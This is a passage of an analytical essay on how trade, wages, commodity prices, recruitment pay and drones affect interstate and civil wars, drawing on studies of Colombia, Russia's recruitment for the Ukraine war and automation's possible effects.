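Most of these disputes fell short of war. Only 11 percent killed 1,000 soldiers or more, and almost a quarter involved only displays of force. The effects have the same direction when only full wars are counted, though there are many fewer cases. The evidence that trade with other countries raises the risk of conflict is much stronger than the evidence that trade with a rival lowers it. When the researchers followed the same pairs of countries over time, only the added risk from trade with other countries remained. They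 attribute this to poor trade data for countries in conflict. They may be right, but the classic argument that trade between two countries discourages war between them still has less support than the headline result suggests.

Their model also assumes that other countries keep trading with both sides. That was usually true after 1950, but the embargo on Iraq in 1990 was an exception. Leaders who expect an embargo also have to weigh the possible loss of trade with the rest of the world.

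Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) shifted attention from trade in goods to finance. It found that countries with more open capital markets had fewer disputes, and that democracy no longer seemed to matter once the analysis included this openness. Part of Gartzke's explanation is that open markets help a government show a rival that its threats are serious. If it makes a threat while investors are free to pull out, its economy suffers at once, and accepting that harm shows its resolve without moving troops. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that Gartzke's dismissal of democracy depended on some questionable statistical choices and on leaving certain communist countries and early years out of the sample. The events of 1914 also suggest that such signals can fail, since investors fled from Vienna and Berlin in July and each side still thought the other would back down.

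### Cutting dependence on a rival

If trade with a rival discourages war, cutting that trade could make war more likely. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply this idea to the United States and China. They estimate that a conventional war between the two in 2014, when the loss would have been largest, would have cut American consumption by 14.4 percent. Lost trade would have accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the rest reflects the general damage that wars do to production, the size of which they based on evidence from past wars.

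In their model, the side with more to lose from a war has to make concessions to keep the peace. In the mid-1990s that was China, and its concessions were worth 0.2 percent of American consumption. The American advantage shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, and by 2015 it was gone. An American government might therefore want to reduce that dependence, but then both countries would have less to lose from a war. In the model, a 25 percent increase in the cost of importing Chinese goods would reduce the chance of settling a dispute peacefully by about 3 percentage points.

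That number depends heavily on an assumption about how uncertain Washington and Beijing are about each other. In the model, the chance of a settlement is the square of the ratio of the two countries' combined cost of war to a measure of this uncertainty, and it is 100 percent whenever the cost equals or exceeds the uncertainty. Nobody knows the real level of uncertainty, so Mayer and colleagues chose a value exactly equal to the combined cost in 2018. From there, a fall of only 1.5 percent in the cost lowers the chance of a settlement to about 97 percent. If the two governments understood each other slightly better, the same fall would make no difference. If they understood each other much worse, war would already be likely, and reducing dependence could make sense as a way of limiting the losses. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 3-point drop is not a forecast.

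### Nuclear weapons, American power, democracy and norms

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious rival explanation for peace among the great powers. When a war could destroy both countries, almost any settlement is better than fighting. Chatagnier and Castelli object that this cannot explain peace between the many countries without nuclear weapons. In their country-level results, nuclear states were more likely to enter deadly disputes, although most nuclear states are large countries with many quarrels. Every conflict between states that PRIO named for 2025 involved a nuclear-armed country, except the one between Thailand and Cambodia. Nuclear weapons don't prevent small wars. But these datasets count Washington and Moscow as a single pair, even though a war between them could have killed more people than all the other wars combined.

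American power probably explains much of the peace in western Europe and among American allies in East Asia. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for large independent forces, and their neighbours had less reason to fear them. American power explains less of the peace in South America or Africa, and the United States has itself started wars, as in Iraq in 2003. Chatagnier and Castelli note that the distribution of power among the strongest states changes too rarely for researchers to learn much about its effects from statistics.

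The evidence on democracy is more striking. Harrison and Wolf reproduce Russett's figures for pairs of countries between 1946 and 1986.

| | Both democratic | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 169 | 1,082 |
| Fought a war | 0% | 3.4% |
| Used force | 4.7% | 21.2% |

Many of those democracies were American allies facing the Soviet Union together, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of American power. Democracy also fails to explain some of the most peaceful regions. East Asia has had very few wars between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979, although many of its governments were authoritarian. In the same decades, China turned to economic reform and the region industrialised faster than anywhere else. East Asia is probably the best regional evidence for Schumpeter's theory, even if American forces in Japan and South Korea also helped keep the peace.

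The norm against conquest has its legal basis in the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids states to use force against another state's territory. Most countries acted on the norm when Iraq annexed Kuwait. In a study published in 2020, the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but that states still seized small areas, often ones with few inhabitants or no garrison. The conquest argument would predict a similar pattern, since an uninhabited island has no workforce to resent the occupier. But Altman argues that states choose such places because they can take them without starting a war. The norm itself also needs explaining, and industry or the memory of two world wars could have produced it.

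The timing favours political explanations for the decline of the largest wars. Great-power war stopped around 1945, when nuclear weapons, American security guarantees and the UN Charter all appeared. Industrialisation began much earlier, and the most industrial states still fought each other in two world wars. Industrial growth plausibly explains part of the decline in smaller wars, especially in East Asia. The case for trade is weaker, because the same growth that increased trade between rivals also made it easier for them to do without each other.

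### Where workers fit in

Few studies of war between states measure labour directly. In Chatagnier and Castelli's data, an industrial sector that produces 30 percent of GDP looks the same whether it employs ten million people or half a million people and many robots. Labour is the only input to production in Martin and colleagues' model, but they chose this to keep the model simple, and their data cover trade rather than workers. The World Bank's *Employment in industry (% of total employment) (modeled ILO estimate)* is a better measure because it gives the share of workers with industrial jobs, but it starts only in 1991, long after most of the decline in great-power war.

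Most factories between 1960 and 2007 needed many workers, so the link between industry and peace is compatible with the idea that needing workers restrains governments. It is equally compatible with the investment-war trade-off, which does not depend on workers. A government with fully automated factories would still give up growth by spending money on a war, and it might give up more if machines earned a higher return than factories do now. Schumpeter's political mechanism would weaken, because workers whom nobody needs to hire would lose the "social power" that industry gave them.

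Separating these two mechanisms would require countries that are rich and productive but need few workers. Oil states come closest. Colgan found that they have a higher rate of disputes, which fits the idea that governments are more cautious when they depend on their people. But the rate is highest under revolutionary leaders, and oil also helps governments pay for weapons, so this is only weak evidence that the need for workers kept other states at peace.

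## Colombia: coffee, oil and recruitment into armed groups

The wage argument is easier to test than claims about war between states, because wages can collapse in one district and stay the same in the next. Something like this happened in Colombia after 1997, when the price of coffee crashed during a civil war. The price of oil, the country's largest export, began to rise soon afterwards. Coffee farms employ a lot of people and oilfields very few, so the two price changes should have had different effects on how many men took up arms.

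### A choice between working and looting

In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's (2008) model in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, people either work for a wage or join raiders, such as car thieves or a guerrilla army, who take a share of everyone's income. People switch between the two until both pay equally well.

Suppose 100 people live in a district where coffee farms pay 10 to anyone who works, and an oilfield earns its owners 1,000. Raiders get in each other's way, so the percentage of the district's income they can steal is twice the square root of their number. One raider can steal 2 percent, four can steal 4 percent and sixteen can steal 8 percent. With 16 raiders, the other 84 people earn 840, so the district's income is 1,840. The raiders take 147 of it, or 9.2 each. A worker also keeps 9.2 after losing 8 percent of a wage of 10, so nobody gains by switching between farm work and raiding.

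| | Wage | Oil income | Raiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Dearer coffee doubles the wage | 20 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Dearer oil doubles oil income | 10 | 2,000 | 36 |

When coffee prices rise, workers have more money for raiders to steal, but wages rise by a larger proportion than the loot. Higher oil prices increase the loot without raising wages, and in the full model they lower wages, because the oil industry grows at the expense of farming and needs fewer workers than farming does.

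These predictions hold only if fighting is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole, a condition that a guerrilla war fought by men with rifles easily meets.

### What happened when prices changed

Communist guerrillas had been fighting the Colombian government since the 1960s. The larger group, the FARC, had an estimated 16,000 to 20,000 fighters, and the ELN had 4,000 to 6,000. In the 1980s landowners and drug traffickers set up private armies against them, and in 1997 these paramilitaries formed a coalition that grew to more than 15,000 men. All these groups recruited rural workers. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage, while FARC fighters usually got food and clothing but no regular salary. The groups also got some of their money from theft and extortion. Paramilitaries, for example, drilled into oil pipelines and forced town officials to hand over public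 money.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared 978 municipalities (roughly equivalent to American counties) from 1988 to 2005. Their records of more than 21,000 violent events came from newspapers and from Catholic priests, who could report on remote areas. They measured how much land each municipality used for coffee and how much oil it produced. They then checked whether violence rose more in coffee areas than elsewhere when coffee prices fell, and more in oil areas when oil prices rose. This method controls for permanent differences between places, such as mountains that suit both coffee and guerrillas, and for changes that affected the whole country at once.

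Colombia was the world's second-largest coffee exporter for most of this period, so fighting there could have moved the world price. To avoid this problem, Dube and Vargas used only the price movements predicted by exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also predicted the area planted with coffee from rainfall and temperature, in case farmers had planted less where they expected fighting. The price crash came mostly from new planting in Vietnam and Brazil, which had nothing to do with Colombia's war.

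The table gives their estimates for an average coffee or oil municipality, relative to places without the product.

| | Coffee price falls, 1997–2003 | Oil price rises, 1998–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guerrilla attacks | +18% | no clear effect |
| Paramilitary attacks | +31% | +14% |
| Clashes between armed groups | +22% | no clear effect |
| Deaths | +14% | no clear effect |
| Hourly wages | −38% | no clear effect |
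| Hours worked | −30% | no clear effect |
| Town revenue from royalties and grants | no clear effect | +5% |
| Politicians kidnapped by paramilitaries | no clear effect | +7% |

The results are close to what the model predicts. Lower coffee prices reduced wages and working hours, and violence by both sides increased. Higher oil prices had little effect on wages but increased municipal revenue, and paramilitaries attacked more often and kidnapped more politicians. The guerrillas did not respond to oil prices, probably because paramilitaries already dominated the few municipalities that had most of the oil. Coal and gold were mostly in guerrilla territory, where higher prices for them led to more guerrilla attacks.

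The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Dube and Vargas describe the price changes as a 68 percent fall for coffee and a 137 percent rise for oil, but these figures are differences in logarithms. Coffee actually lost about half its value, and oil nearly quadrupled. The percentages for violence also seem to divide the effect of the whole price change by the seven or eight years it took, although the calculation behind them is already in attacks per year. Without that division, the coffee crash would have added about 0.63 guerrilla attacks a year to the average coffee municipality by 2003, compared with an average of 0.49 a year across all municipalities over the whole period. The estimates for wages and deaths are the least precise of the coffee results, and the effect on deaths narrowly loses statistical significance under a different method.

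### Coca, soldiers and hired protection

A switch from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine, does not seem to explain the fighting in coffee areas. Newspapers at the time said that farmers were making this switch and that armed groups were fighting over the drug trade. But data, mostly from satellite images, show no significant increase in coca planting in coffee areas when coffee prices fell, and the results hold when Dube and Vargas leave out every municipality that grew coca in any year with data.

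The army's own attacks increased in coffee areas, which suggests it was fighting harder there. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to cheaper coffee leaving the government with less money for soldiers. Migration does not explain them either.

Two findings count against the main alternative explanation for the oil result, which is that town governments used their extra revenue to hire paramilitaries as guards. If they had, the effect should have been larger where parties with paramilitary links controlled the council, and it wasn't. Paramilitary massacres of civilians also rose with the oil price, which is hard to reconcile with paramilitaries being hired for protection.

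Nobody counted recruits, so the evidence that men joined armed groups because their wages had fallen is indirect. Poverty could also have led to violence by making villagers angrier with the government or less willing to inform on the guerrillas. Lost wages lead to violence in all three explanations, so which one is right matters little for automation.

A more important limitation is that the method compares places with one another, so it cannot separate new violence from violence that moved in from elsewhere. Guerrillas might have shifted their operations to districts where recruits had become cheap. If machines replaced workers everywhere at once, there would be no cheaper districts to move to, and the national effect could be smaller than the local estimates imply.

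### Other countries and other products

To find out whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 350 studies and kept 46 that used price changes from outside the places they studied. They could put 37 of these on a common scale. The figures below show how far conflict changes, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much something typically varies.)

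| Product | Average in these studies | Average allowing for differences between places | Number of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm products | −0.021* | −0.009 | 45 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010* | +0.010* | 13 |
| Minerals dug by hand | +0.004* | +0.004 | 16 |
| Minerals from industrial mines | 0.000 | +0.003 | 4 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The numbers look tiny partly because of their scale. By the first estimate for farm products, the 190 percent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent.

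The second column of figures is the better guide to a country that nobody has studied. In that column, the oil effect is as strong as in the first, but the farm effect is less than half as large and could be due to chance. The evidence that valuable loot attracts violence is therefore stronger than the evidence that good wages prevent it. However, some of the variation between farm studies fits the model. In the Philippines, for example, higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew the bananas, not where small, labour-intensive farms did.

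Conflict increases when the prices of alluvial diamonds and gold rise, which is a problem for the wage argument. Digging for these minerals by hand employs many unskilled people, so higher prices should draw men away from armed groups. Conflict probably increases because the minerals are easy to steal and carry. Industrial mines use a lot of capital and few workers, but the prices of the minerals they produce have no detectable effect on conflict, perhaps because companies guard their output and move the most valuable metals in armoured vehicles. There are only four estimates for industrial mines, but they suggest that capital-intensive wealth increases conflict only when armed groups can get at it.

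McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, found that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in food-producing areas and increased fighting over the produce. Farmers had more to lose by becoming soldiers, but people who had to buy their food became poorer and had more reason to take it.

### Do lower wages start civil wars?

Colombia was already at war in 1988, so its coffee crash can't show whether low wages start wars. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found no effect of export prices on the outbreak of new conflicts in developing countries, even after large price changes in countries at high risk. Higher prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly, but the evidence for this was weak.

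*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and reached a different conclusion about farm products. The disagreement is over how to combine the prices of a country's exports into one index. Bazzi and Blattman updated each product's weight as its share of exports changed. But if unrest cuts coffee from 60 to 40 percent of a country's exports, such an index will move even when no price has changed. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a rise of one standard deviation in the farm price index made the outbreak of civil war about 30 percent less likely.

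Fixed weights are better for isolating the effect of prices, because political trouble often disrupts exports before a war begins. Still, it is uncomfortable that a result about the causes of civil war depends on how an index is built. Ciccone also got weaker results from an index that used only each country's main farm export. There is reasonable evidence for the wage argument as an explanation of how intense wars become once they are under way, but the evidence that it explains their outbreak is more fragile.

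### More unemployment, fewer attacks

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) more directly challenges the idea that jobless men fill the ranks of insurgent groups. It compared local unemployment with insurgent violence in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. Places with higher unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces, whereas we would expect more if the idea were right. Unemployment had no significant relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

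Berman and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that armies pay for tips about insurgents, and poor people will sell information for less. The other is that checkpoints and blast walls reduce violence but also cause unemployment, by keeping workers and goods from getting to market. If the second is right, the figures would be little help in judging whether jobs keep men out of armed groups. The study also had no outside event like the coffee crash to change employment, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Colombian one.

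But the study also questions the wage argument's assumption that armed groups are short of men. A group that plants roadside bombs may need only a few skilled members and a population that won't report them. Creating another thousand jobs would then do little to stop it. Colombia's armed groups held territory with thousands of fighters, so they had much more use for cheap recruits.

### Replacing the lost income

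If poverty drives recruitment, a government could try to replace lost wages. An Indian law of 2005 promised every rural household 100 days of paid public work a year. Before the programme began, bad monsoons reduced farm incomes and led to more violence in areas with a Maoist insurgency. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found that the programme made this link much weaker, because families could turn to public work when the harvest failed. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence rose at first where the programme arrived, apparently because villagers began helping the police. Both findings could be right, since Fetzer studied the response to bad harvests, while Khanna and Zimmermann studied the programme's first months.

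The Indian programme paid people for working, which is crucial in the Dal Bó model. In the district with 16 raiders, the government could tax the oil owners 323 and add the money to the pay of everyone who works. Each worker would then get about 3.5 more, and the number of raiders would fall to nine. If the government instead divided the money equally among all 100 people, raiders would receive as much of it as workers, and 16 people would still raid.

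In this model, a basic income paid to everyone would therefore not reduce looting. In practice, people might lose the income if they joined an armed group, because a guerrilla in the jungle may have trouble collecting it and a government can stop paying known fighters. A trial with former fighters in Liberia suggests that payments other than wages can help if people would lose them by leaving to fight. The men who expected a future cash payment cut back most on illegal work and on their involvement with recruiters for a war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

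### If machines replace the workers

Job losses caused by imports are a reasonable stand-in for job losses caused by machines, because in both cases employers stop needing people who still want to work. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Feigenberg and Kensuke Teshima studied Mexican cities where factories lost business to Chinese competitors. Cocaine trafficking and violence increased as manufacturing jobs disappeared. As in Colombia, the effect was strongest where armed groups, in this case trafficking organisations, were already present and ready to recruit.

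Automation could combine the effects of cheaper coffee and more expensive oil. If machines in the example district cut the wage from 10 to 5 and raised the owners' income from 1,000 to 1,500, the number of raiders would rise from 16 to 64. The exact figure depends on an invented formula for theft, but both changes increase the number of raiders because it depends on how large the owners' income is relative to the wage.

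This danger is limited because raiders have to be able to reach the new wealth. A data centre is harder to rob than a pipeline, although an armed group could still threaten to blow it up or extort money from the officials who tax it. The government might also replace the lost wages in a way that gives people a reason to stay out of armed groups.

Cheap labour helps an armed group only if the group still needs labour. If factories automate while militias still fight with men and rifles, fighting becomes even more labour-intensive compared with the rest of the economy, and the model's prediction holds. If militias automate too, the prediction no longer follows, because a group that needs only ten technicians and a supply of drones gains little from mass unemployment and can keep fighting when wages are high.

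## The war in Ukraine: lost trade, the price of soldiers and the use of drones

Russia recruits soldiers for its war in Ukraine much as Colombia's paramilitaries did, by offering poor men more than they can earn at home. But Russia recruits tens of thousands of men a month, and its budgets show what they cost. The war, which began with a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, also broke up one of the world's largest trading relationships. Both armies now use drones for much of what artillery and infantry used to do.

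### Trade with the European Union

In 2021 Russia and the European Union traded goods worth about €257 billion, by the European Commission's count. That was about a sixth of Russia's GDP but less than 2 percent of the EU's. The EU accounted for more than a third of Russia's foreign trade, and Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's imported gas. By 2024 sanctions and Russia's cuts to gas supplies had reduced the trade to about €67 billion.

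Russia lost much less income than this suggests. Its economy shrank by between 1 and 2 percent in 2022 and then grew for two years, because the state was ordering weapons and China and India bought oil that Europe no longer wanted. Energy prices rose so much in 2022 that Russia earned more from exports than in 2021. Gas in Europe briefly cost more than ten times its usual price, and governments set aside hundreds of billions of euros to help with energy bills, but European countries found other suppliers. As in the First World War, countries replaced a good deal of the trade they had lost. This fits Martin and colleagues' finding that trade with the rest of the world makes conflict with a neighbour more likely.

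Vladimir Putin probably expected to lose even less. Inozemtsev (2026) thinks in *Deathonomics* that he most likely expected a quick victory. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU imposed limited sanctions and kept buying gas, and the next year European companies agreed to help build a second pipeline under the Baltic. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, later said that nobody had predicted it. A loss that a leader doesn't expect can't deter him. Europe's need for gas may even have encouraged Putin to think that its governments would back down, just as each side in 1914 had thought the other would.

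Russia and Ukraine had stopped trading much with each other before the 2022 invasion. Ukraine sent about a quarter of its exports to Russia in 2013 but about 5 percent in 2021, after years of trade bans and fighting in the Donbas. Trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia had fallen in a similar way before they went to war in 1914.

McCallion (2022), in *So long to the capitalist peace*, calls the invasion a "real-time refutation" of the theory that commerce keeps the peace. The invasion does refute the crudest version of that theory, the journalist Thomas Friedman's claim that no two countries with a McDonald's had ever fought each other. But one war can't refute the claim that trade lowers the risk of war. Russia has not directly attacked the EU countries with which it traded most, though NATO's nuclear weapons would explain that even if trade had no effect, so the case is weak evidence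 either way about close trading partners. It is better evidence that a leader who wants territory badly enough and expects a short war will risk a very large trading relationship.

### What Russia pays for a soldier

In September 2022 Russia called up about 300,000 reservists. Inozemtsev estimates that at least 800,000 people fled the country, and businesses ran short of workers. Since then the government has relied mainly on men who sign contracts for money, and the regions have competed to attract them.

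| Date | Typical payment for signing (rubles) |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2022 | 50,000–100,000 |
| June 2024 | 485,000 |
| Early 2025 | 1,400,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,280,000 |
| December 2026 | 1,680,000 |

The 2022 figure is from Inozemtsev, the next is from Re: Russia's *People vs. Drones* (2024), and the early 2025 figure is from *More War, Less Money*. The last two figures are regional averages from *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (2026) by Janis Kluge, a researcher in Berlin. Kluge estimates how many men enlist by dividing government spending on bonuses by the size of the bonus. The averages cover different sets of regions, so only the last two are closely comparable.

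Most recruits also get 400,000 rubles from the federal government. The two payments now total 2.08 million rubles, about twenty months of the average wage, which was 103,014 rubles in August 2026 according to Kommersant's *Росстат* (2026). A year earlier they were worth about eighteen months' wages. On 4 December 2026 the Defence Ministry proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 rubles, then withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026).

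Monthly pay has risen far more slowly than bonuses. The minimum for a soldier at the front was 195,000 rubles in late 2022, and The Bell, a Russian business publication, has since put starting pay at 210,000. In 2024 Re: Russia calculated that war pay was almost three times the average wage. At 210,000 rubles it would now be only about twice the average, so bonuses have had to make up the difference.

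When a state conscripts soldiers, it takes their time without paying what it is worth, so the cost of the work they give up is hidden. Russia now pays that cost openly. Putin says about 700,000 troops are in the combat zone. If all of them had civilian jobs at the average wage, they would earn about 865 billion rubles a year. Their military pay, at 210,000 rubles a month each, comes to about 1.76 trillion. Kluge expects recruitment to cost at least another 1 trillion in 2026, including federal, municipal and company bonuses and recruiters' fees. Russia is therefore spending around three times what these men could earn at home, even before it compensates the families of the dead. Roughly, the part equal to civilian pay covers lost wages and the rest is for danger.

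Not every soldier is on these terms, and many would earn less than the average wage as civilians, so the civilian wage probably accounts for less than a third of the price of a soldier. Most of the rest is payment for the danger. In Meduza's *Russia's military recruitment numbers remain steady* (2026), Kluge estimates that about a fifth of those who enlist in a year will die over the following year. If AI pushed down civilian wages, soldiers would become cheaper. The saving could be more than a third, because poorer men may also accept less money for the same risk.

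### Who enlists

The federal government pays the families of dead soldiers more than 10 million rubles. If a man receives 2.08 million for signing up, serves for a year at 210,000 a month and is then killed, his family receives about 14.6 million in total. Earning that much would take him almost twelve years at the average wage, or twenty years at 60,000 rubles a month. The second figure is close to Inozemtsev's estimate of fifteen to twenty years for a typical region.

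The offer mostly attracts people with poor alternatives. CEPA's *Death without glory* describes an analysis by The Bell of almost 170,000 recorded deaths. About 1 in 5,000 residents of Moscow had died, compared with about 1 in 200 in Tuva, a poor republic on the Mongolian border. Death rates were higher where more people lived below the poverty line of about 19,000 rubles a month, and the link was clearer when The Bell counted only contract recruits. Among volunteers, men aged 45 to 50 had the heaviest losses. Fakti reported an analysis by the BBC and the news site Mediazona, which found that 67 percent of the dead came from places with fewer than 100,000 people, where less than half the population lives.

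This is what the wage argument would predict, and it extends the argument from rebel groups to a national army. But poverty doesn't explain everything. Ingushetia is as poor as Tuva but has lost far fewer men, and CEPA suggests the Kremlin avoids recruiting heavily in parts of the North Caucasus where it once faced an insurgency. Some volunteers also don't sign up freely. Kluge describes police officers who are paid to send men to the front, and recruits who sign to escape prison or debt. In the Kemerovo region, the fee for bringing in a recruit is 115,000 rubles, more than an average month's wage, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regions raise military recruitment bonuses as enlistment falls* (2026).

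Civilian employers still compete strongly with the army for men. Unemployment was 2.2 percent in September 2026, according to Govorit Moskva's *Росстат*. But the labour market has begun to loosen. BFM.ru's *Рост зарплатных предложений в промышленности опередил инфляцию* reported in October that job advertisements had fallen by 17 percent in a year while the number of CVs had risen by 28 percent. Yet 12 percent fewer men signed up in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though the labour market had loosened and the average regional bonus had risen by 31 percent.

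Perhaps most of the men who would enlist for less money have already done so. Kuznets (2026), in *Does Russia Have Enough Soldiers to Keep Waging War Against Ukraine?*, thinks the number willing to fight for money is dwindling. Fear of dying may also have grown. Enlistment seems to have increased in early 2025, when a ceasefire looked possible, and Kluge attributes this to men hoping to collect the bonus without fighting. If so, recruits respond to danger as well as to pay.

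### Has the price limited the war?

The cost has probably limited the size of the army. Putin put the number of troops at 700,000 in both September 2025 and June 2026. The Insider's *Mobilization 2.0* (2026) cites the military analysts Michael Kofman and Greg Wehner, who found that the force grew quickly in 2023, more slowly in 2024 and hardly at all in 2025. The regions reportedly had to find 409,000 recruits in 2026. Kluge counted 327,000 by the end of November, so the regions would need another 82,000 in December, but they have lately been signing about 30,000 a month.

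The reason the army stopped growing is less clear. Kuznets estimates that in 2025 Russia recruited at least 1,000 soldiers a day and permanently lost no more than about 600 a day, including those too badly hurt to return. At those rates, the army should have grown by almost 150,000 in a year. Either its losses were higher than Kuznets thinks or many of the recruits never reached the combat zone.

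Russia can still afford to replace its losses. Kluge put the cost of recruitment at around 0.5 percent of GDP in early 2026, when the Defence Ministry was reporting war spending about ten times as large. Total military spending was over 10 percent of GDP in the first half of the year, according to Kluge's *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026* (2026). The strain is greater in the regions, which have had to cut other spending. The republic of Sakha postponed pay rises for public employees, and Volgograd cancelled a youth festival while raising its signing bonus to 3.4 million rubles.

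Several regions have also cut the money they give to the families of the dead. Bashkortostan reduced its payment from 2 million rubles to 100,000, and Orenburg stopped paying altogether. Kluge thinks the regions did this because the money does little to attract recruits, who don't like to think about being killed. The much larger federal payment serves to pacify bereaved families and make their neighbours jealous, so the two groups are less likely to unite against the war.

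Russia has concentrated the deaths among a minority and paid them for it, so most citizens bear little of the burden that Kant expected to make them hesitate to consent to war. *How has the war in Ukraine affected Russian sentiments?* (2024) found that incomes grew faster in regions with more deaths, and found no sign that support for Putin faded faster there. Those regions also supported the war more strongly at the start, so the money may not explain this result. People in Russia also have good reasons not to tell a pollster that they oppose the war.

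The government still avoids another open mobilisation. Eckel's *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers* describes coercive recruiting that some Russians call "creeping" mobilisation. The risk of refusal has therefore affected how Russia raises its army, and probably its size, but has not ended the war.

### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukraine has less than a third of Russia's population and relies much more on conscription. In 2024 it lowered the minimum draft age from 27 to 25, but it has not drafted younger men, who are few because the birth rate was very low when they were born. In 2025 it offered men aged 18 to 24 a package of 1 million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service. Only a few hundred signed up in the first two months.

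In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for about two million men who had avoided the draft. People who believe their country should defend itself may still not want to spend years at the front without knowing when they can go home.

Refusal to fight has hurt Ukraine, the country under attack, although the consent argument treats refusal as a restraint on war. If a defender's people can refuse more easily than an aggressor's, the aggressor may expect to win more. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is one reason it has turned to machines so quickly.

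### What the machines do

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes how soldiers remotely controlled armed ground vehicles and aerial drones to overrun the positions, clear mines and set up a defence. The attack was an experiment, and most ground robots still do support work, such as carrying supplies forward and bringing the wounded back.

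Small flying drones have changed the fighting far more. Since 2025 Ukrainian and Western officials have mostly attributed 70 to 80 percent of casualties to them. These estimates are rough, because a drone often destroys a vehicle that a mine or shell has already stopped. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's explosive drones failed to reach their targets. The drones worked best alongside artillery.

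Drones also need a lot of people. A typical crew has a pilot, someone who flies a second drone to find targets, and a technician who prepares the explosives and makes repairs. Others drive the crew to the front, install software or build replacement drones. Ukraine has been producing millions of drones each year. Nobody has published a reliable count of everyone involved. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which limit their range. Severini reports that both sides have also fielded fully autonomous drones, and that some have killed soldiers.

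Russia has set up a separate branch for drones and is trying to recruit tens of thousands of people for it. Kuznets argues that the army's usual recruits, who are often unemployed or in prison, are poorly suited to this work. The new branch promises recruits that they can leave after a year, a promise other contract soldiers don't get. In February 2026 one of the country's best universities offered its students money to join, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg State University offers students €550 signing bonus* (2026). Drones have led the army to seek a different kind of worker, though it still wants large numbers of its usual recruits.

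Machines have not made the war less deadly for soldiers either. Mediazona's *Four years of war* (February 2026) listed 200,000 Russian dead by name, and Kuznets estimates that the true total at the end of 2025 was up to 400,000. Drones can find and hit people many kilometres behind the front, which makes it very hard to evacuate the wounded. They let an army hold a stretch of front with fewer infantry, but those who remain are in more danger. Machines can keep one side's soldiers safe if the enemy has few machines, as when the United States bombed militants in Pakistan, but Russia and Ukraine both have huge numbers of them.

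### Are leaders readier to fight when machines take the risk?

Severini argues that robotic forces change the politics of war, making it "more palatable, even routine". The political scientist Jonathan Caverley had already developed a similar theory in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). He argues that when machines do most of the fighting and taxes fall mainly on the rich, the average voter gets protection at somebody else's expense and will support more force than the country as a whole should want.

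Suppose three voters earn 20, 30 and 100. A war would cost 15 and give each voter a sense of security worth 4, or 12 in all, so the country would be better off without it. If the government pays for machines with a 10 percent income tax, the voters pay 2, 3 and 10. The two poorer voters gain more than they pay, so the vote is two to one for war. If the government fights with conscripts instead, and the burden on each voter is equivalent to 5, all three vote against the war because each would lose more than they gain.

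Caverley finds support in opinion surveys and in the histories of Britain, the United States and Israel. He argues, for example, that American leaders relied on heavy firepower in Vietnam, although it was poorly suited to a guerrilla war, because voters would rather spend money than lose lives. Vietnam is an awkward example, since the United States also conscripted many men and lost 58,000 lives. Governments also borrow to fund wars, so voters may not notice who will eventually pay. The theory concerns democracies, and Russia doesn't fit it anyway, because poor men do much of the fighting and in January 2026 the government raised value-added tax, which all shoppers pay.

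James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested public attitudes more directly in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They asked Americans about imaginary military operations, varying at random whether these used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. People were more willing to support force with drones than with ground troops. The difference between drones and piloted aircraft was smaller, which makes sense because American pilots already ran little risk against weak opponents. The purpose of the mission also affected the answers. Such experiments can isolate the effect of the weapon, but agreeing to an imaginary strike is very different from starting a war, and voters' opinions are only one of the things leaders consider.

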